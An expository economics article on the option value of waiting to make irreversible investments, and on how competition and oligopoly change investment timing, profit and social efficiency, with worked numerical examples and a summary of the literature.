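# The option value of waiting in competitive and oligopolistic industries

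## What is the option to wait, and what would it mean for it to survive competition?

The option to wait is a firm's freedom to postpone an investment that it cannot undo. A company planning a copper mine or a new drug can invest today or wait a year to see how the market develops. If it waits, it gives up the revenue it would have earned in the meantime, but it learns something about demand and can drop the plan if the news is bad. Economists value this freedom with the mathematics of stock options, in a field called "real options". The basic model describes one firm with an opportunity that nobody else can take. Few industries look like that, and since the 1990s economists have asked how much of the value of waiting is left when rivals can move first.

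Waiting has this value only because the investment is irreversible. The cost of one unit of investment, written I, is sunk, meaning that the firm cannot recover it once the money is spent. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, explains why a steel mill counts as a sunk cost even though its owner could sell it to another steel company. The owner will want to sell when the price of steel has fallen, and by then the mill will have lost its value to every other steel company too. Airlines are close to the opposite case, since they can lease planes or resell them in an active second-hand market.

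### A factory that can wait a year

The usual textbook rule is to invest whenever a project's net present value is above zero. Net present value is the project's expected revenue, discounted for the delay in receiving it, minus its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses a small example to show where this rule goes wrong. A widget factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so the net present value of building now is $300.

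Suppose the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up. That plan is worth $386 today, $86 more than building now. Waiting loses the firm $100 of revenue but saves about $73 of interest on the postponed $800. The delay therefore costs roughly $27. But if the price falls, the factory will be worth only $550, so waiting avoids a $250 loss. A 50% chance of avoiding that loss a year from now is worth about $114 today.

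If the factory cost less than $642, the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the protection gained, and the firm should build at once. If the firm had to choose between building today and never building, the textbook rule would be correct.

### The price at which a lone firm invests

In the widget example, all uncertainty ends after a year. In most markets it continues, so the standard model lets the price move at random forever. The model usually assumes geometric Brownian motion, in which the price changes by a random percentage in every short interval. The average change is μ a year, and the volatility σ measures the spread around that average. Because each change is independent of earlier ones, uncertainty about the price, measured by the variance of its logarithm, grows in proportion to the number of years ahead.

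McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved the investment problem for a project whose value follows this process. In the version for prices, a firm can pay I at any time for a project that produces one unit a year forever with no running costs. With a discount rate r, which must exceed μ, a project started at price P is worth P/(r − μ), so the break-even price is (r − μ)I. The task is to find the trigger, the price at which the firm should stop waiting and invest.

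Write F(P) for the value of the still unused opportunity. It brings in no income, so the whole return from holding it has to come from its expected rise in value:

rF = μP F′ + ½σ²P² F″

The left side is the return that the firm requires. On the right stand the gain from the price trend and the gain from volatility, which is positive because the firm profits from large rises and can ignore large falls. A function of the form F = AP^β solves the equation if β satisfies

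½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0.

This quadratic has one positive and one negative root. The negative root would make the opportunity infinitely valuable as the price approached zero, which is absurd, so β is the positive root. It is larger than 1 whenever r exceeds μ.

Two unknowns remain, the constant A and the trigger P*, and two conditions at the trigger determine them. Economists call the first condition value matching. At the moment of investing, the opportunity that the firm gives up has to be worth exactly what the firm gets for it:

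A(P*)^β = P*/(r − μ) − I

The other condition, smooth pasting, requires the two sides to have the same slope at that point as well as the same height:

βA(P*)^(β−1) = 1/(r − μ)

Multiplying the slope condition by P* and dividing it by the value-matching condition removes A and leaves

P* = β/(β − 1) × (r − μ)I.

The trigger is the break-even price times β/(β − 1), the uncertainty multiple. Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, interpret the multiple as a required level of profitability, so the firm invests only once the project is worth that many times its cost.

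For example, suppose r is 4%, μ is zero and σ is 20% a year, which is about the volatility of the stock market as a whole, according to McDonald and Siegel. The quadratic becomes 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β = 2 and the uncertainty multiple is also 2. The break-even price is 0.04I and the trigger is 0.08I, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

Smooth pasting is the less obvious of the two conditions, and the same numbers show why it has to hold. An extra dollar on the price always adds $25 to the value of the finished project. If the firm planned to invest at 0.06I, an extra dollar just below that price would add only about $17 to the value of the opportunity. At 0.06I the firm would then do better to wait another day, because it would gain $25 for each dollar the price rose and lose only about $17 for each dollar it fell. The random price movement over a day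 is around 1%, while the interest is about a hundredth of 1%, so the expected gain from waiting easily exceeds the interest lost. If the firm instead planned to invest at 0.10I, the slope of the opportunity there would be 30, which is steeper than 25, so slightly below 0.10I the firm could already get more by investing than its plan is worth. The slopes are equal only at 0.08I, where the firm gains nothing by moving the trigger either way.

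Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, reach the same trigger by a route that needs no option theory. A higher trigger gives the firm a larger net benefit, but later, and so at a heavier discount. If the price today is P₀, the expected discount factor for a trigger P is (P₀/P)^β. For a firm that starts at the break-even price of 0.04I, the choice looks like this:

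| Price at which the firm invests | Project value minus cost | Expected discount factor | Value of the plan today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04I | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.06I | 0.5I | 0.44 | 0.22I |
| 0.08I | 1.0I | 0.25 | 0.25I |
| 0.10I | 1.5I | 0.16 | 0.24I |
| 0.12I | 2.0I | 0.11 | 0.22I |

A shop faces the same trade-off when it sets a price, since a higher margin means fewer sales. Dixit and colleagues show that the formulas are identical, except that β replaces the elasticity of demand. The table also shows that the value changes little near the optimum. A firm that invests at 0.10I instead of 0.08I loses only 4% of the value, while one that invests at the break-even price loses all of it.

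The trigger is a price, so the date of investment is uncertain. If μ is zero, a price that starts at 0.04I has an even chance of never reaching the trigger of 0.08I, so half of these projects never go ahead. The multiple rises with volatility, from about 1.4 at a σ of 10% to about 2.8 at 30%. As σ goes to zero, the multiple falls to 1 and the textbook rule is correct again.

The reliability of the factor of two depends on how prices move. Many prices do not drift freely. Pindyck mentions that the prices of commodities such as copper may tend back towards the long-run cost of production. When Dixit and colleagues assumed that a project's value reverts in this way, the markup was no longer a constant percentage. If the value is already twice its normal level, the firm expects it to fall and has little reason to wait for a higher one.

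### Letting rivals in

The analysis so far assumes that nobody else can take the opportunity. In practice, that protection comes from a patent, a piece of land, know-how that others lack, or something similar. A simple way to model weaker protection is to let the opportunity vanish at random. McDonald and Siegel showed that a constant yearly probability of losing the project works like an addition to the discount rate. In the example with round numbers, a 4% chance each year that somebody else takes the project raises β to about 2.6 and lowers the multiple from 2 to about 1.6. The firm waits less, but it still holds off until the project is well past break-even.

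Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues object that such a model doesn't explain why rivals enter when they do. This matters because rivals watch the same price and pay much the same sunk cost, so they are most likely to enter when the price is high, which is when the waiting firm hoped to profit. A model that accounts for this has to derive all the firms' investment decisions together, and the result depends on how the firms compete.

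Perfect competition is the extreme case. There are many firms, each too small to affect the price through its own output, and anyone can enter by paying I. But when many firms enter, total output grows and the price falls.

In Cournot competition, a few firms each choose how much to produce, taking the others' quantities as given and knowing that their own output lowers the price. In an example from Pindyck's antitrust paper, the price equals 10 minus total output and production costs nothing. A monopolist would sell 5 units at a price of 5. Two Cournot firms sell 3⅓ units each, at a price of 3⅓.

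How strongly extra output lowers the price depends on the demand elasticity, written γ: the percentage fall in the quantity demanded when the price rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 2, one percent more output lowers the price by about half a percent. (Some papers use the same letter for the inverse.)

Pindyck then considers a newcomer deciding whether to enter against a monopolist at a sunk cost of 33.3. The 10 in the demand curve will become either 20 or 0 in the next period, with equal probability. Entering now has a net present value of zero, while waiting and entering only if demand has grown is worth 5.6, so the newcomer waits. If there are two newcomers, the market has room for only one of them, because three firms would earn 25 each even if demand grew, which is less than the sunk cost. A newcomer who waits may therefore find that the other has already entered.

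### Three meanings of "survive"

When economists ask whether the option value of waiting survives competition, they can have different things in mind.

One is delay, meaning that the industry still holds back until the price is well above break-even. This can happen under perfect competition. Leahy (1993), in *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium*, showed that a lone firm's investment rule may remain optimal there. With the round numbers above, the competitive trigger, which is the price at which the industry expands, is 0.08I, the same price at which the lone firm invests.

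Another is profit, measured by the rent at exercise, which is the net present value of a unit at the moment of investment, per unit of sunk cost, counting the investments that rivals will make later. The lone firm pays I for a project worth 2I, so its rent is 1. A firm that enters a perfectly competitive industry at the same price of 0.08I earns a rent of zero. Whenever demand would push the price higher, new firms enter and hold it down. The entrant still faces years of low prices but gets none above 0.08I, so its unit is worth I instead of 2I. *Irreversible investment and industry equilibrium* (Baldursson and Karatzas, 1997) proved for a very general class of random processes that small investors in such an industry make no pure profit and are indifferent between entering and staying out.

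These two meanings are easy to confuse because both involve a "zero net present value". The net present value is zero at 0.04I if a firm ignores later entry, and at 0.08I if it takes later entry into account. For example, Bouis, Huisman and Kort (2006), in *Investment in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, summarise Steven Grenadier's 2002 model of Cournot firms as one in which competition drastically erodes the value of waiting and brings investment close to the point of zero net present value. This refers to profit, and a reader who took it to mean that firms invest near the break-even price of 0.04I would get the price wrong by a factor of two. Even the claim about profit may not hold for every small group of firms. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, finds that firms can keep a positive option value if their plans respond to the capital already in place, and that simpler plans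 lead to the perfectly competitive outcome.

The remaining meaning concerns whether investment is timed right for society, counting everybody's gains and losses. Economists judge this by imagining a planner who chooses all investment to maximize total value to consumers minus all costs. Lucas and Prescott (1971), in *Investment Under Uncertainty*, showed that a competitive industry with random demand behaves as if it were solving this kind of problem, and Baldursson and Karatzas extended the equivalence to irreversible investment. So competition can remove all the profit from waiting while firms still delay investment as long as the planner would.

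The equivalence holds only if firms bear all the costs of what they do, and often they don't. McDonald and Siegel open their paper with a canal through the Everglades, whose cost includes the loss of a park that nobody can restore. For companies that build the most advanced AI systems, the corresponding question is how long they should wait, given McDonald and Siegel's number, when part of the harm from moving early falls on others. In the example, suppose each unit of investment does one-off damage of 0.5I to people outside the industry. A planner would count a cost of 1.5I and wait for a price of 0.12I. Perfectly competitive firms pay only I, so they invest at 0.08I, which is too early even though it is twice the break-even price and they earn no rent.

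## Why do competitive firms that ignore future entry still invest at the right time?

The investment rule for a lone firm is based on the assumption that nothing stops the price from rising after the firm invests. In a perfectly competitive industry, entry by other firms stops it, but Leahy found that the same rule can still hold. A firm that calculates its trigger price on the false assumption that nobody will enter after it can still invest at the right time.

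### How entry puts a ceiling on the price

Leahy models the industry as a continuum of negligibly small firms with randomly fluctuating demand. In a simple version of the model, any firm can enter on the same terms as the lone firm, paying I to produce one unit of output a year forever. Leahy also lets firms leave at a cost, but the main result doesn't depend on this.

While no firms enter, capacity stays constant and the price moves with demand, growing at the average rate μ with volatility σ. Suppose firms enter whenever the price reaches some level p*. If demand grows enough that the price would otherwise rise 1% above p*, new firms enter and keep it at p*. With a demand elasticity of 2, this takes about 2% more capacity. When demand shrinks, no firms leave, because they can't recover their sunk costs and producing costs them nothing. So the price moves freely below p* but never rises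 above it.

Capacity then depends on the highest level that demand has ever reached. After a slump, nobody invests until demand returns to its previous peak. *Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution* (Caballero and Pindyck, 1996) simulates an industry of this type in which units also fail at random. In the simulation, investment almost stopped and the number of units shrank while demand was falling, and entry picked up again once demand recovered.

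If an industry starts with a price above p*, a group of firms enters at once and brings the price down to that ceiling (Moretto 2007, *Competition and Irreversible Investments under Uncertainty*). Since the firms outside are identical, some random mechanism has to decide which of them enter.

### Where the ceiling has to lie

To find p*, start with the value V(P) of a unit that is already producing. Its owner receives the price P plus any expected change in the unit's value, and together these have to provide the required return:

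rV = P + μPV′ + ½σ²P²V″

This is the lone firm's equation with one more term, because a finished unit earns revenue and an unused opportunity doesn't. A unit becomes worthless as the price approaches zero, which leaves solutions of the form

V(P) = P/(r − μ) − BP^β.

The first term is the value of the unit if nobody else ever enters. The second is the loss from later entry, which grows quickly with the price because entry gets closer as the price nears the ceiling.

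B and p* are still unknown, and two conditions at the ceiling determine them. One is that V has a slope of zero there. At the ceiling the price can fall but can't rise, so with a volatility of 20% the owner expects it to be roughly 1% lower a day later. Suppose that the unit lost half a percent of its value for each percent off the price. The owner would then expect to lose about half a percent in a day, while a day's revenue comes to about 0.02% of the value of the unit. Nobody would hold a unit on those terms. Its value therefore has to level off as the price approaches the ceiling:

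1/(r − μ) = βB(p*)^(β−1)

Free entry supplies the other condition. If a unit at the ceiling were worth more than I, more firms would enter, and if it were worth less, none would. Hence

p*/(r − μ) − B(p*)^β = I.

According to the slope condition, the loss B(p*)^β equals a fraction 1/β of p*/(r − μ). Putting this into the free-entry condition gives

p* = β/(β − 1) × (r − μ)I,

which is the trigger of a lone firm facing a price that nobody holds down.

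With the example's numbers, the ceiling is 0.08I. The loss B(p*)^β is then I, which accounts for the difference in value between the lone firm's unit (2I) and an entrant's unit (I).

A different ceiling would not last. In this example, a unit at the ceiling is always worth 12.5 times the ceiling price, half what it would be worth without later entry. If firms held the price down to 0.06I, each new unit would be worth 0.75I, and entrants would lose a quarter of their investment. If they let it rise to 0.10I, a new unit would be worth 1.25I, and other firms would enter sooner to get the profit.

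A firm that enters when the price is at its ceiling of 0.08I earns an average of 0.04I a year over the unit's life, with later years discounted. That average equals the break-even price. The ceiling has to be well above break-even because the price spends so much time below the ceiling. Caballero and Pindyck point out that the ordinary rule would apply again if firms could recover their sunk cost at any time. The ceiling in this example would then be 0.04I.

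The shape of the demand curve affects how many firms enter, but it doesn't appear in the formula for p*. This is one difference from a monopoly. The lone firm in the comparison takes the price as given, while a monopolist knows that each new unit lowers the price of all its other units. *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx 2009) shows that, with the same technology and demand, a monopolist therefore waits for a higher price than a competitive industry does.

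### Why the myopic firm's mistake does no harm

A myopic firm decides when to invest as if nobody would invest after it. It knows how demand behaves and how much capacity the industry has today, but expects that capacity to stay the same forever. Baldursson and Karatzas call such an investor "a strange economic construct" because he understands the whole economy except his own industry.

At 0.08I the myopic firm thinks that a unit is worth 2I, twice its true value. Investing now also means giving up the chance to invest later, which the firm overvalues by the same amount because it believes that it could enter profitably at a high price. The table shows both mistakes for the example, in multiples of I. The first pair of columns gives the values that a myopic firm calculates, and the second pair gives the true values.

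| Price today | Myopic: invest now | Myopic: wait | True: invest now | True: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02I | −0.50 | 0.06 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 0.04I | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.06I | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.08I | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, later entry lowers the value of investing and the value of waiting by the same amount, so the difference between them, which alone determines the decision, doesn't change. The two reductions are equal for any values of r, μ and σ because the slope condition that determines B is the lone firm's smooth-pasting condition. BP^β, the loss from later entry, therefore equals the lone firm's option value at every price. Moretto expresses the value of an active firm as the value a myopic firm assigns to an active firm minus the value it assigns to an idle one.

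A little algebra shows why the loss can't affect the timing. Let the price today be P₀, and suppose that a firm plans to invest when the price reaches p. The expected discount factor is (P₀/p)^β, so the plan is worth

(P₀/p)^β × [p/(r − μ) − Bp^β − I] = (P₀/p)^β × [p/(r − μ) − I] − BP₀^β.

The last term doesn't contain p, because later entry lowers the firm's profits only once the price has reached the ceiling, and by then a firm with any trigger below the ceiling is already in the industry. Later entry therefore costs the firm the same amount in present value whichever trigger it chooses. The firm can ignore this cost and maximize the rest, which is the lone firm's problem.

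This argument holds even if B differs from its equilibrium value. Suppose the other firms are too cautious and let the price rise to 0.10I. A small firm that enters at 0.08I makes a profit of 0.20I. If it waits for 0.10I, it makes 0.25I, but the delay reduces the expected present value to 0.16I, so 0.08I is still the best trigger. If the other firms are too eager and enter at 0.06I, the price never reaches 0.08I. A firm with that trigger stays out, which is also the right choice because the unit would be worth less than it cost.

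Kardaras, Pavlis and Zervos (2025), in *A Dynamic Competitive Equilibrium Model of Irreversible Capacity Investment with Stochastic Demand*, found the same robustness in a richer model where producers differ in their costs, discount rates and starting capacity. Each producer's best rule for expanding does not depend on the others' rules, as long as they expand only when the price reaches a record high.

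The argument also holds, under some conditions, for a limited number of firms that each invest once. In *Market-Entry Sequencing under Uncertainty*, Chevalier-Roignant, Huchzermeier and Trigeorgis (2010) split a firm's value into the part that a myopic firm would calculate and a negative part, which they call competitive erosion. The erosion depends on when rivals enter, not on the firm's own trigger, so it doesn't affect the firm's decision. This requires rivals to stick to their plans whatever the firm does. The firm must also keep its place in the order of entry, because if it waits until the next rival has entered, it will face more competitors when it invests. These conditions aren't a concern for a firm in a continuum, because it is too small for rivals to react to and every place in the order is equally good.

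The myopic firm invests at the right time only because it makes two mistakes that offset each other. It ignores the effect of later entry on the value of a new factory, and it values the right to build later as highly as a lone firm would. A manager who corrects only the first mistake calculates, at a price of 0.08I, a net present value of zero and an option value of I, so she doesn't build. She never will, because the price never goes higher. A manager who ignores both later entry and the value of waiting invests at the break-even price of 0.04I and loses a quarter of the sunk cost on every unit.

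### The planner's version of the problem

Baldursson and Karatzas started by asking what would be best for society, which Leahy had not done when he proved his result. Their proof gives a deeper reason why the myopic calculation works.

Their planner decides how much capacity Q the industry has at each moment, and can't remove capacity once it is there. Let X stand for the state of demand and p(q, X) for the price at which buyers would take exactly q units. The benefit to society from Q units is the amount that buyers would be willing to pay for them. This is the area under the demand curve, written S(Q, X). What buyers actually pay doesn't matter here, since it only moves money from them to the firms. With E for an expected value, the planner maximizes

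E[ ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) S(Q_t, X_t) dt − ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) I dQ_t ].

The second integral adds up the cost of new capacity as the planner builds it.

The planner's problem looks much harder than a single firm's. A firm picks one date to invest, which is an optimal stopping problem. The planner has to choose a whole path for capacity, Q. This is a singular control problem, because the best path is flat most of the time and grows only at isolated instants, with no well-defined rate of growth. Baldursson and Karatzas turned it into a collection of stopping problems by numbering the units of capacity in the order in which the planner builds them. A path for capacity is then a list of dates, one for each unit. The date for unit 100, for example, is when capacity reaches 100.

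Unit q adds p(q, X) to the benefit at every moment after the planner builds it. It goes on doing so no matter how many units come later, because each later unit gets credit for its own addition. If the planner builds unit q at time τ, its contribution to total surplus is

E[ ∫_τ^∞ e^(−rt) p(q, X_t) dt − e^(−rτ) I ].

This is also the profit that a myopic firm expects if it enters at τ and believes that capacity will stay at q forever.

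The total surplus from new investment is the sum of these contributions, so no plan can do better than to build every unit at its own best date. These dates don't conflict, because more capacity lowers the price at any given level of demand, and the best date for unit 101 is therefore never earlier than the best date for unit 100. This lets the planner solve each unit's problem separately. When demand follows geometric Brownian motion, the planner builds each unit when p(q, X) first reaches p*. Baldursson and Karatzas credit Roy Radner with a picture of this solution, in which small investors stand in a line and each assumes that industry capacity is the amount corresponding to his place. At any time, the right amount of investment includes every unit up to that of the last myopic investor in the line who would have entered by then.

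The myopic firm overestimates its own profit, but its estimate correctly measures what its unit contributes to society. Suppose demand has grown since the firm entered, so that the price would be 0.12I without later entry, but entry holds it at 0.08I. The buyer of the firm's unit saves the 0.04I that the firm had expected to earn, and the planner counts that amount whoever receives it. In this accounting, a unit built when the price is 0.08I is worth 2I to society, with I going to its owner and I to buyers.

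Steg (2009), in *Irreversible Investment in Oligopoly*, reaches the same equivalence with a shorter argument that doesn't involve myopic investors. He considers the expected discounted revenue from one more unit, taking into account all later investment. In equilibrium this revenue can never exceed the cost of the unit, or another firm would enter. It must also equal the cost whenever a firm invests, or that firm would regret investing. The planner's solution must meet the same two conditions, because otherwise he could gain by adding a little more capacity or would regret capacity he had added. The planner has only one best plan, so the competitive industry must follow it.

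### How far the proof reaches

The equivalence between firms and planner holds even without geometric Brownian motion, which the formula for p* relies on. In Baldursson and Karatzas's model, demand can depend on its entire past in any way, as long as nobody can foresee the future. The cost of investing can also vary at random, and running costs can rise as the industry grows. For example, if prices tend to return to a normal level, a myopic firm that calculates its trigger correctly for such prices will still enter when the planner wants it to. Baldursson and Karatzas also show that a firm with correct expectations about later entry can do no better than to enter when the myopic firm does.

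Some of the other assumptions are more restrictive. All capacity always runs at full output, and every investor faces the same costs. Capital may wear out or become more or less productive, but only at rates that are the same across the industry. If the industry's total investment has a fixed limit, the results still hold when capital lasts forever but generally fail when it wears out. When they fail, the small investor's interests no longer match the planner's, and ignoring future entry is no longer the best policy.

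The requirement of identical costs seems to matter less for timing than for profit. The model by Kardaras and colleagues has no newcomers, its producers face diminishing returns as they expand, and the price has no fixed ceiling. Each producer still expands when the return on additional capacity reaches the break-even return times the uncertainty multiple, calculated with its own discount rate. The delay therefore doesn't depend on free entry, although the zero profit does.

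A more basic requirement is that each new firm lowers the others' profits. This fails for telephones and fax machines, which are of little use until other people have them. Moretto studied an industry in which profit per firm rises with the number of firms up to a certain size and then falls. Below that size, a firm that enters alone earns less than those that enter later, so each would rather let the others go first. Either nobody ever enters, or a group of firms enters at once. The group enters when demand is strong enough for profit per firm to reach p* at the size where that profit is highest. A firm that assumed it was the last to enter would get the timing wrong, because it needs others to follow.

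### Firms that wait for nothing

The right to enter later is worth nothing to a firm in Leahy's industry, because anyone can enter for the same sunk cost. At a price of 0.04I, a lone firm could sell its opportunity to enter for 0.25I, while a competitive firm would find no buyer. Competitive firms still wait until the price reaches 0.08I, the trigger given by the formula in Steg's 2009 paper. His 2010 talk slides, *Irreversible Investment in Oligopoly*, sum up perfect competition as entry at zero net present value with "no delay", but this net present value already counts later entry.

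Competitive firms wait because investing earlier would lose them money. At 0.06I, a competitive firm's project is worth 6% less than it costs, whereas a lone firm's project is worth more than it costs and the firm holds back in the hope of something better. Both face an opportunity cost of investing now, but for different reasons. Pindyck (1991), in *A Note on Competitive Investment under Uncertainty*, traces the competitive firm's opportunity cost to the effect of irreversible entry on the distribution of future prices.

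Waiting still has social value even when it has no private value to firms. According to Baldursson and Karatzas, the gain to society from being able to expand the industry equals the sum of the option values that myopic investors would put on all the units not yet built. At a price of 0.04I, the next unit adds 0.25I to that sum. No firm can collect any of the sum, but firms still invest at the times that maximize it.

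At a price of 0.07I, a firm entering a competitive industry would lose about 2% of its investment, so new firms stay out. A regulator who saw no entry at a price 75% above break-even might well suspect that the incumbents were keeping competitors out.

A legal limit on the price would then do harm. Dixit (1991), in *Irreversible Investment with Price Ceilings*, studied a competitive industry in which the government sets a limit below the natural ceiling. Firms wait for stronger demand, because they need to be confident that the price will stay at the limit for a long time. In the round-number example, firms facing a limit of 0.06I wait to enter until demand would support a price of 0.09I without the limit. With a limit of 0.05I, they wait until demand would support 0.125I. As the limit approaches the break-even price of 0.04I, the required demand grows without bound and investment stops.

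## Why does uncertainty shared by a whole industry delay investment when a single firm's luck does not?

So far, demand has been the only random element, and every firm has faced the same price. Firms also have luck of their own, such as a plant that turns out more productive than its twin or the loss of their best engineer. For a lone firm with a protected opportunity, the trigger depends only on the total volatility of what the project would earn, whatever the source. In a competitive industry the source matters. In Caballero and Pindyck's model, firms wait for a higher price when demand for the whole industry becomes more volatile, but their trigger stays the same when only the luck of individual firms becomes more volatile.

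### Good news attracts entrants

The model's industry consists of a very large number of small productive units. A unit can be a whole firm or one of several plants that a firm owns. In an early draft, Caballero and Pindyck suggest thinking of coffee trees, which all have the same expected yield but different actual yields. Anyone can add a unit by paying the sunk cost I. Units leave the industry only when they fail, which happens at random at a constant average rate per year, and the owner of a failed unit gets nothing back. Changes in demand or in the industry's average productivity affect every unit, while other shocks change the productivity of a single unit relative to that average.

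Suppose that each unit earns $10 a year, and that new units enter whenever earnings would otherwise rise above that level. Next year demand will change. If the number of units stayed the same, each would earn either $12 or $8, with equal probability. If demand falls, no unit leaves and each earns $8. If demand rises, new units enter until each earns $10 again. Expected earnings per unit are therefore $9. If demand is more volatile, so that the two possibilities with a fixed number of units are $14 and $6, expected earnings drop to $8.

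Now suppose that demand is steady, but one unit's productivity will rise or fall by 20%. Its owner earns either $12 or $8, for an average of $10. Nobody enters if the unit's productivity rises, because a newcomer can't copy its luck and would expect only average productivity. If the change were 40% in either direction, the average would still be $10.

An investor has to recover the sunk cost from average earnings. If earnings of $10 are just enough when nothing is uncertain, they are too little once demand is uncertain, so firms wait until earnings are higher. Caballero and Pindyck see this as an example of the "bad news principle", which Ben Bernanke described in 1983. Uncertainty about a single unit has no such effect, and waiting does not resolve it either. A firm that waits a year can see how demand has developed, but it cannot observe the yield of a tree that nobody has planted.

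A monopolist also holds back when demand is uncertain, but it does so because its own investment may later leave it with more capital than it wants. Caballero showed in 1991 that, with constant returns to scale, this reason for caution weakens as demand for a firm's product becomes more elastic. That result applies to uncertainty about a single firm, so it does not show that competition breaks the link between uncertainty and investment in general. When the uncertainty is about the whole industry, competitors also invest when conditions are good, which limits each firm's gains.

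### How a unit's luck drops out of the entry condition

The output of unit i is A(t)a_i(t), where A is the industry's average productivity and a_i is the unit's productivity relative to that average. Across all units, a_i averages 1. Let T be the random date at which the unit fails. Whenever firms are entering, the expected revenue of a new unit has to equal its cost:

I = E[ ∫₀^T e^(−rt) P(t)A(t)a_i(t) dt ]

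The unit's revenue is proportional to a_i, and one unit is too small for its luck to affect the price. So only the expected value of a_i matters, and for a newcomer that is 1. If λ is the failure rate, the probability that a unit survives for t years is e^(−λt). The condition becomes

I = E[ ∫₀^∞ e^(−(r+λ)t) P(t)A(t) dt ].

The relative productivity a_i has disappeared, so its volatility can't affect the decision to enter. The only part of the unit's individual risk that remains is the failure rate λ. The results would be the same if, instead of risking failure, every unit lost a fraction λ of its capacity to wear and tear each year with certainty.

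Caballero and Pindyck call this "an extreme result", which according to their draft depends on the assumption that entrants can't select their luck. *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment* (Pindyck and Solimano, 1993) considers firms that know their productivity before they enter. These firms have different triggers and invest at different times. Each trigger is harder to calculate because it depends on how many firms are already producing. But every firm still waits for a higher return when aggregate demand or productivity becomes more volatile.

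### How much higher the required return is

Suppose for simplicity that average productivity is constant and equal to 1, so that a unit's revenue is the price. If nobody enters, the price grows for two reasons. One is that demand grows: the price that buyers would pay for a given quantity rises by an average of g a year. The other is that failures reduce the number of units by λ a year, which raises the price by λ/γ, where γ is the demand elasticity. Hence μ = g + λ/γ. The discount rate is r + λ, as in the entry condition. With these changes, the entry rule has the familiar form

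p* = β/(β − 1) × (r + λ − μ)I,

where β is the positive root of ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − (r + λ) = 0.

Caballero and Pindyck use a discount rate of 6%, a failure rate of 3%, demand growth of 2% and a demand elasticity of 2. The price would then grow at 2% + 1.5% = 3.5% a year without entry, and the break-even price is 9% − 3.5% = 5.5% of the sunk cost. They call this figure the neoclassical cost of capital, meaning the return that firms would require in a world without frictions. At a volatility of 10%, the equation for β is

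0.005β(β − 1) + 0.035β − 0.09 = 0.

This gives β ≈ 2.20 and a multiple of about 1.84, so firms enter when a unit earns 10.1% of its cost per year. At a volatility of 20%, they wait until it earns 12.6%. The table adds two other volatilities and the revenue an entrant can expect in the distant future if its unit survives, calculated from the paper's formula.

| Volatility of demand | Uncertainty multiple | Annual revenue at entry, % of sunk cost | Expected revenue in the distant future, % of sunk cost |
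|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 1.84 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| 15% | 2.04 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 2.28 | 12.6 | 5.4 |

In every row, annual revenue over the unit's life, with later years discounted, averages 9% of the sunk cost, just enough to cover the discount rate and the risk of failure. When demand is more volatile, revenue is likely to fall further after entry, so the firm has to earn more in the early years to make up for it.

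In the first row, firms require 9% even without uncertainty, and the multiple is 1.64 instead of 1, because the break-even price of 5.5% is based on the price growing by 3.5% a year. Entry prevents this growth even when everybody can foresee it. (In the example with round numbers, μ was zero, so there was no growth to prevent.) Firms would also require 9% if they could recover the sunk cost at any time. This makes 9% a better baseline than 5.5% for measuring the effect of uncertainty. At a volatility of 10%, firms require 4.6 percentage points more than the break-even return, but uncertainty accounts for only 1.1 of these points. At 20%, it accounts for 3.6 of the 7.1 points.

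The other parameters matter less. Growth in demand lowers the trigger because the price recovers sooner after a slump. Without growth, the required return at 10% volatility would be 10.7%. Demand elasticity also affects the trigger, unlike in the simpler model without failures, because the failure of other units raises the price by less when demand is more elastic. Doubling the elasticity to 4 only raises the required return from 10.1% to about 10.3%.

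### When individual luck speeds up entry

In this model, an owner with bad luck can only wait for the unit to fail. Caballero and Pindyck discuss what changes if owners have more choices.

A unit may have some scrap value. Suppose a unit costs $100 and turns out, after entry, to be worth either $150 or $50, so that on average it is worth its cost. If the owner can scrap a bad unit for $70, the average rises to $110. With a wider spread of $180 and $20, it rises to $125. Greater uncertainty about individual units therefore leads firms to enter at a lower price. Scrap value also weakens the effect of industry-wide uncertainty because it limits the loss when demand collapses.

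The option to shut down temporarily has a similar effect. A unit with revenue of $10 and running costs of $6 earns $4. If luck instead makes revenue $15 or $5 with equal probability, the owner earns $9 in a good year and avoids the running costs in a bad one by closing, which earns nothing. The average profit is then $4.50. Such a profit function is convex, meaning that good luck adds more to profit than equally bad luck takes away. Profits are also convex if the owner can hire more workers in good years and fewer in bad ones.

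Convex profits make industry-wide uncertainty more attractive too, and this could outweigh the effect of entry. Pindyck showed that it doesn't when the horizon is infinite, because the opportunity cost of investing now is larger than the increase in the value of a unit. Uncertainty therefore still reduces investment.

A guaranteed minimum price, the opposite of the legal price ceilings that Dixit studied, limits the losses from weak demand. This weakens the effect of industry-wide uncertainty but does not affect a single unit's luck. In a comment published with Pindyck and Solimano's paper, Robert Hall gives a different kind of exception, equipment that is more useful when conditions are unpredictable. Snowmaking equipment is common at New England's ski areas because their weather varies so much, and less common in Colorado, which has less snow but more predictable weather.

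These cases make the claim that a single firm's luck has no effect seem fragile. The difference between firm-specific and industry-wide uncertainty is more robust, because in each case the firm's own luck either leaves the investment trigger unchanged or lowers it.

### What the manufacturing data can show

Caballero and Pindyck applied their model to US manufacturing from 1958 to 1986, using 20 broad industries, such as food, and 443 narrower ones within them, such as beer (two-digit and four-digit industries in government statistics). For each industry and year, they estimated the profit from an additional unit of capital, using data on output, prices, capital, labour and materials and assuming perfect competition. The standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in this profit, their measure of volatility, was around 10% in the broad industries and typically two or three times as high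 in the narrow ones.

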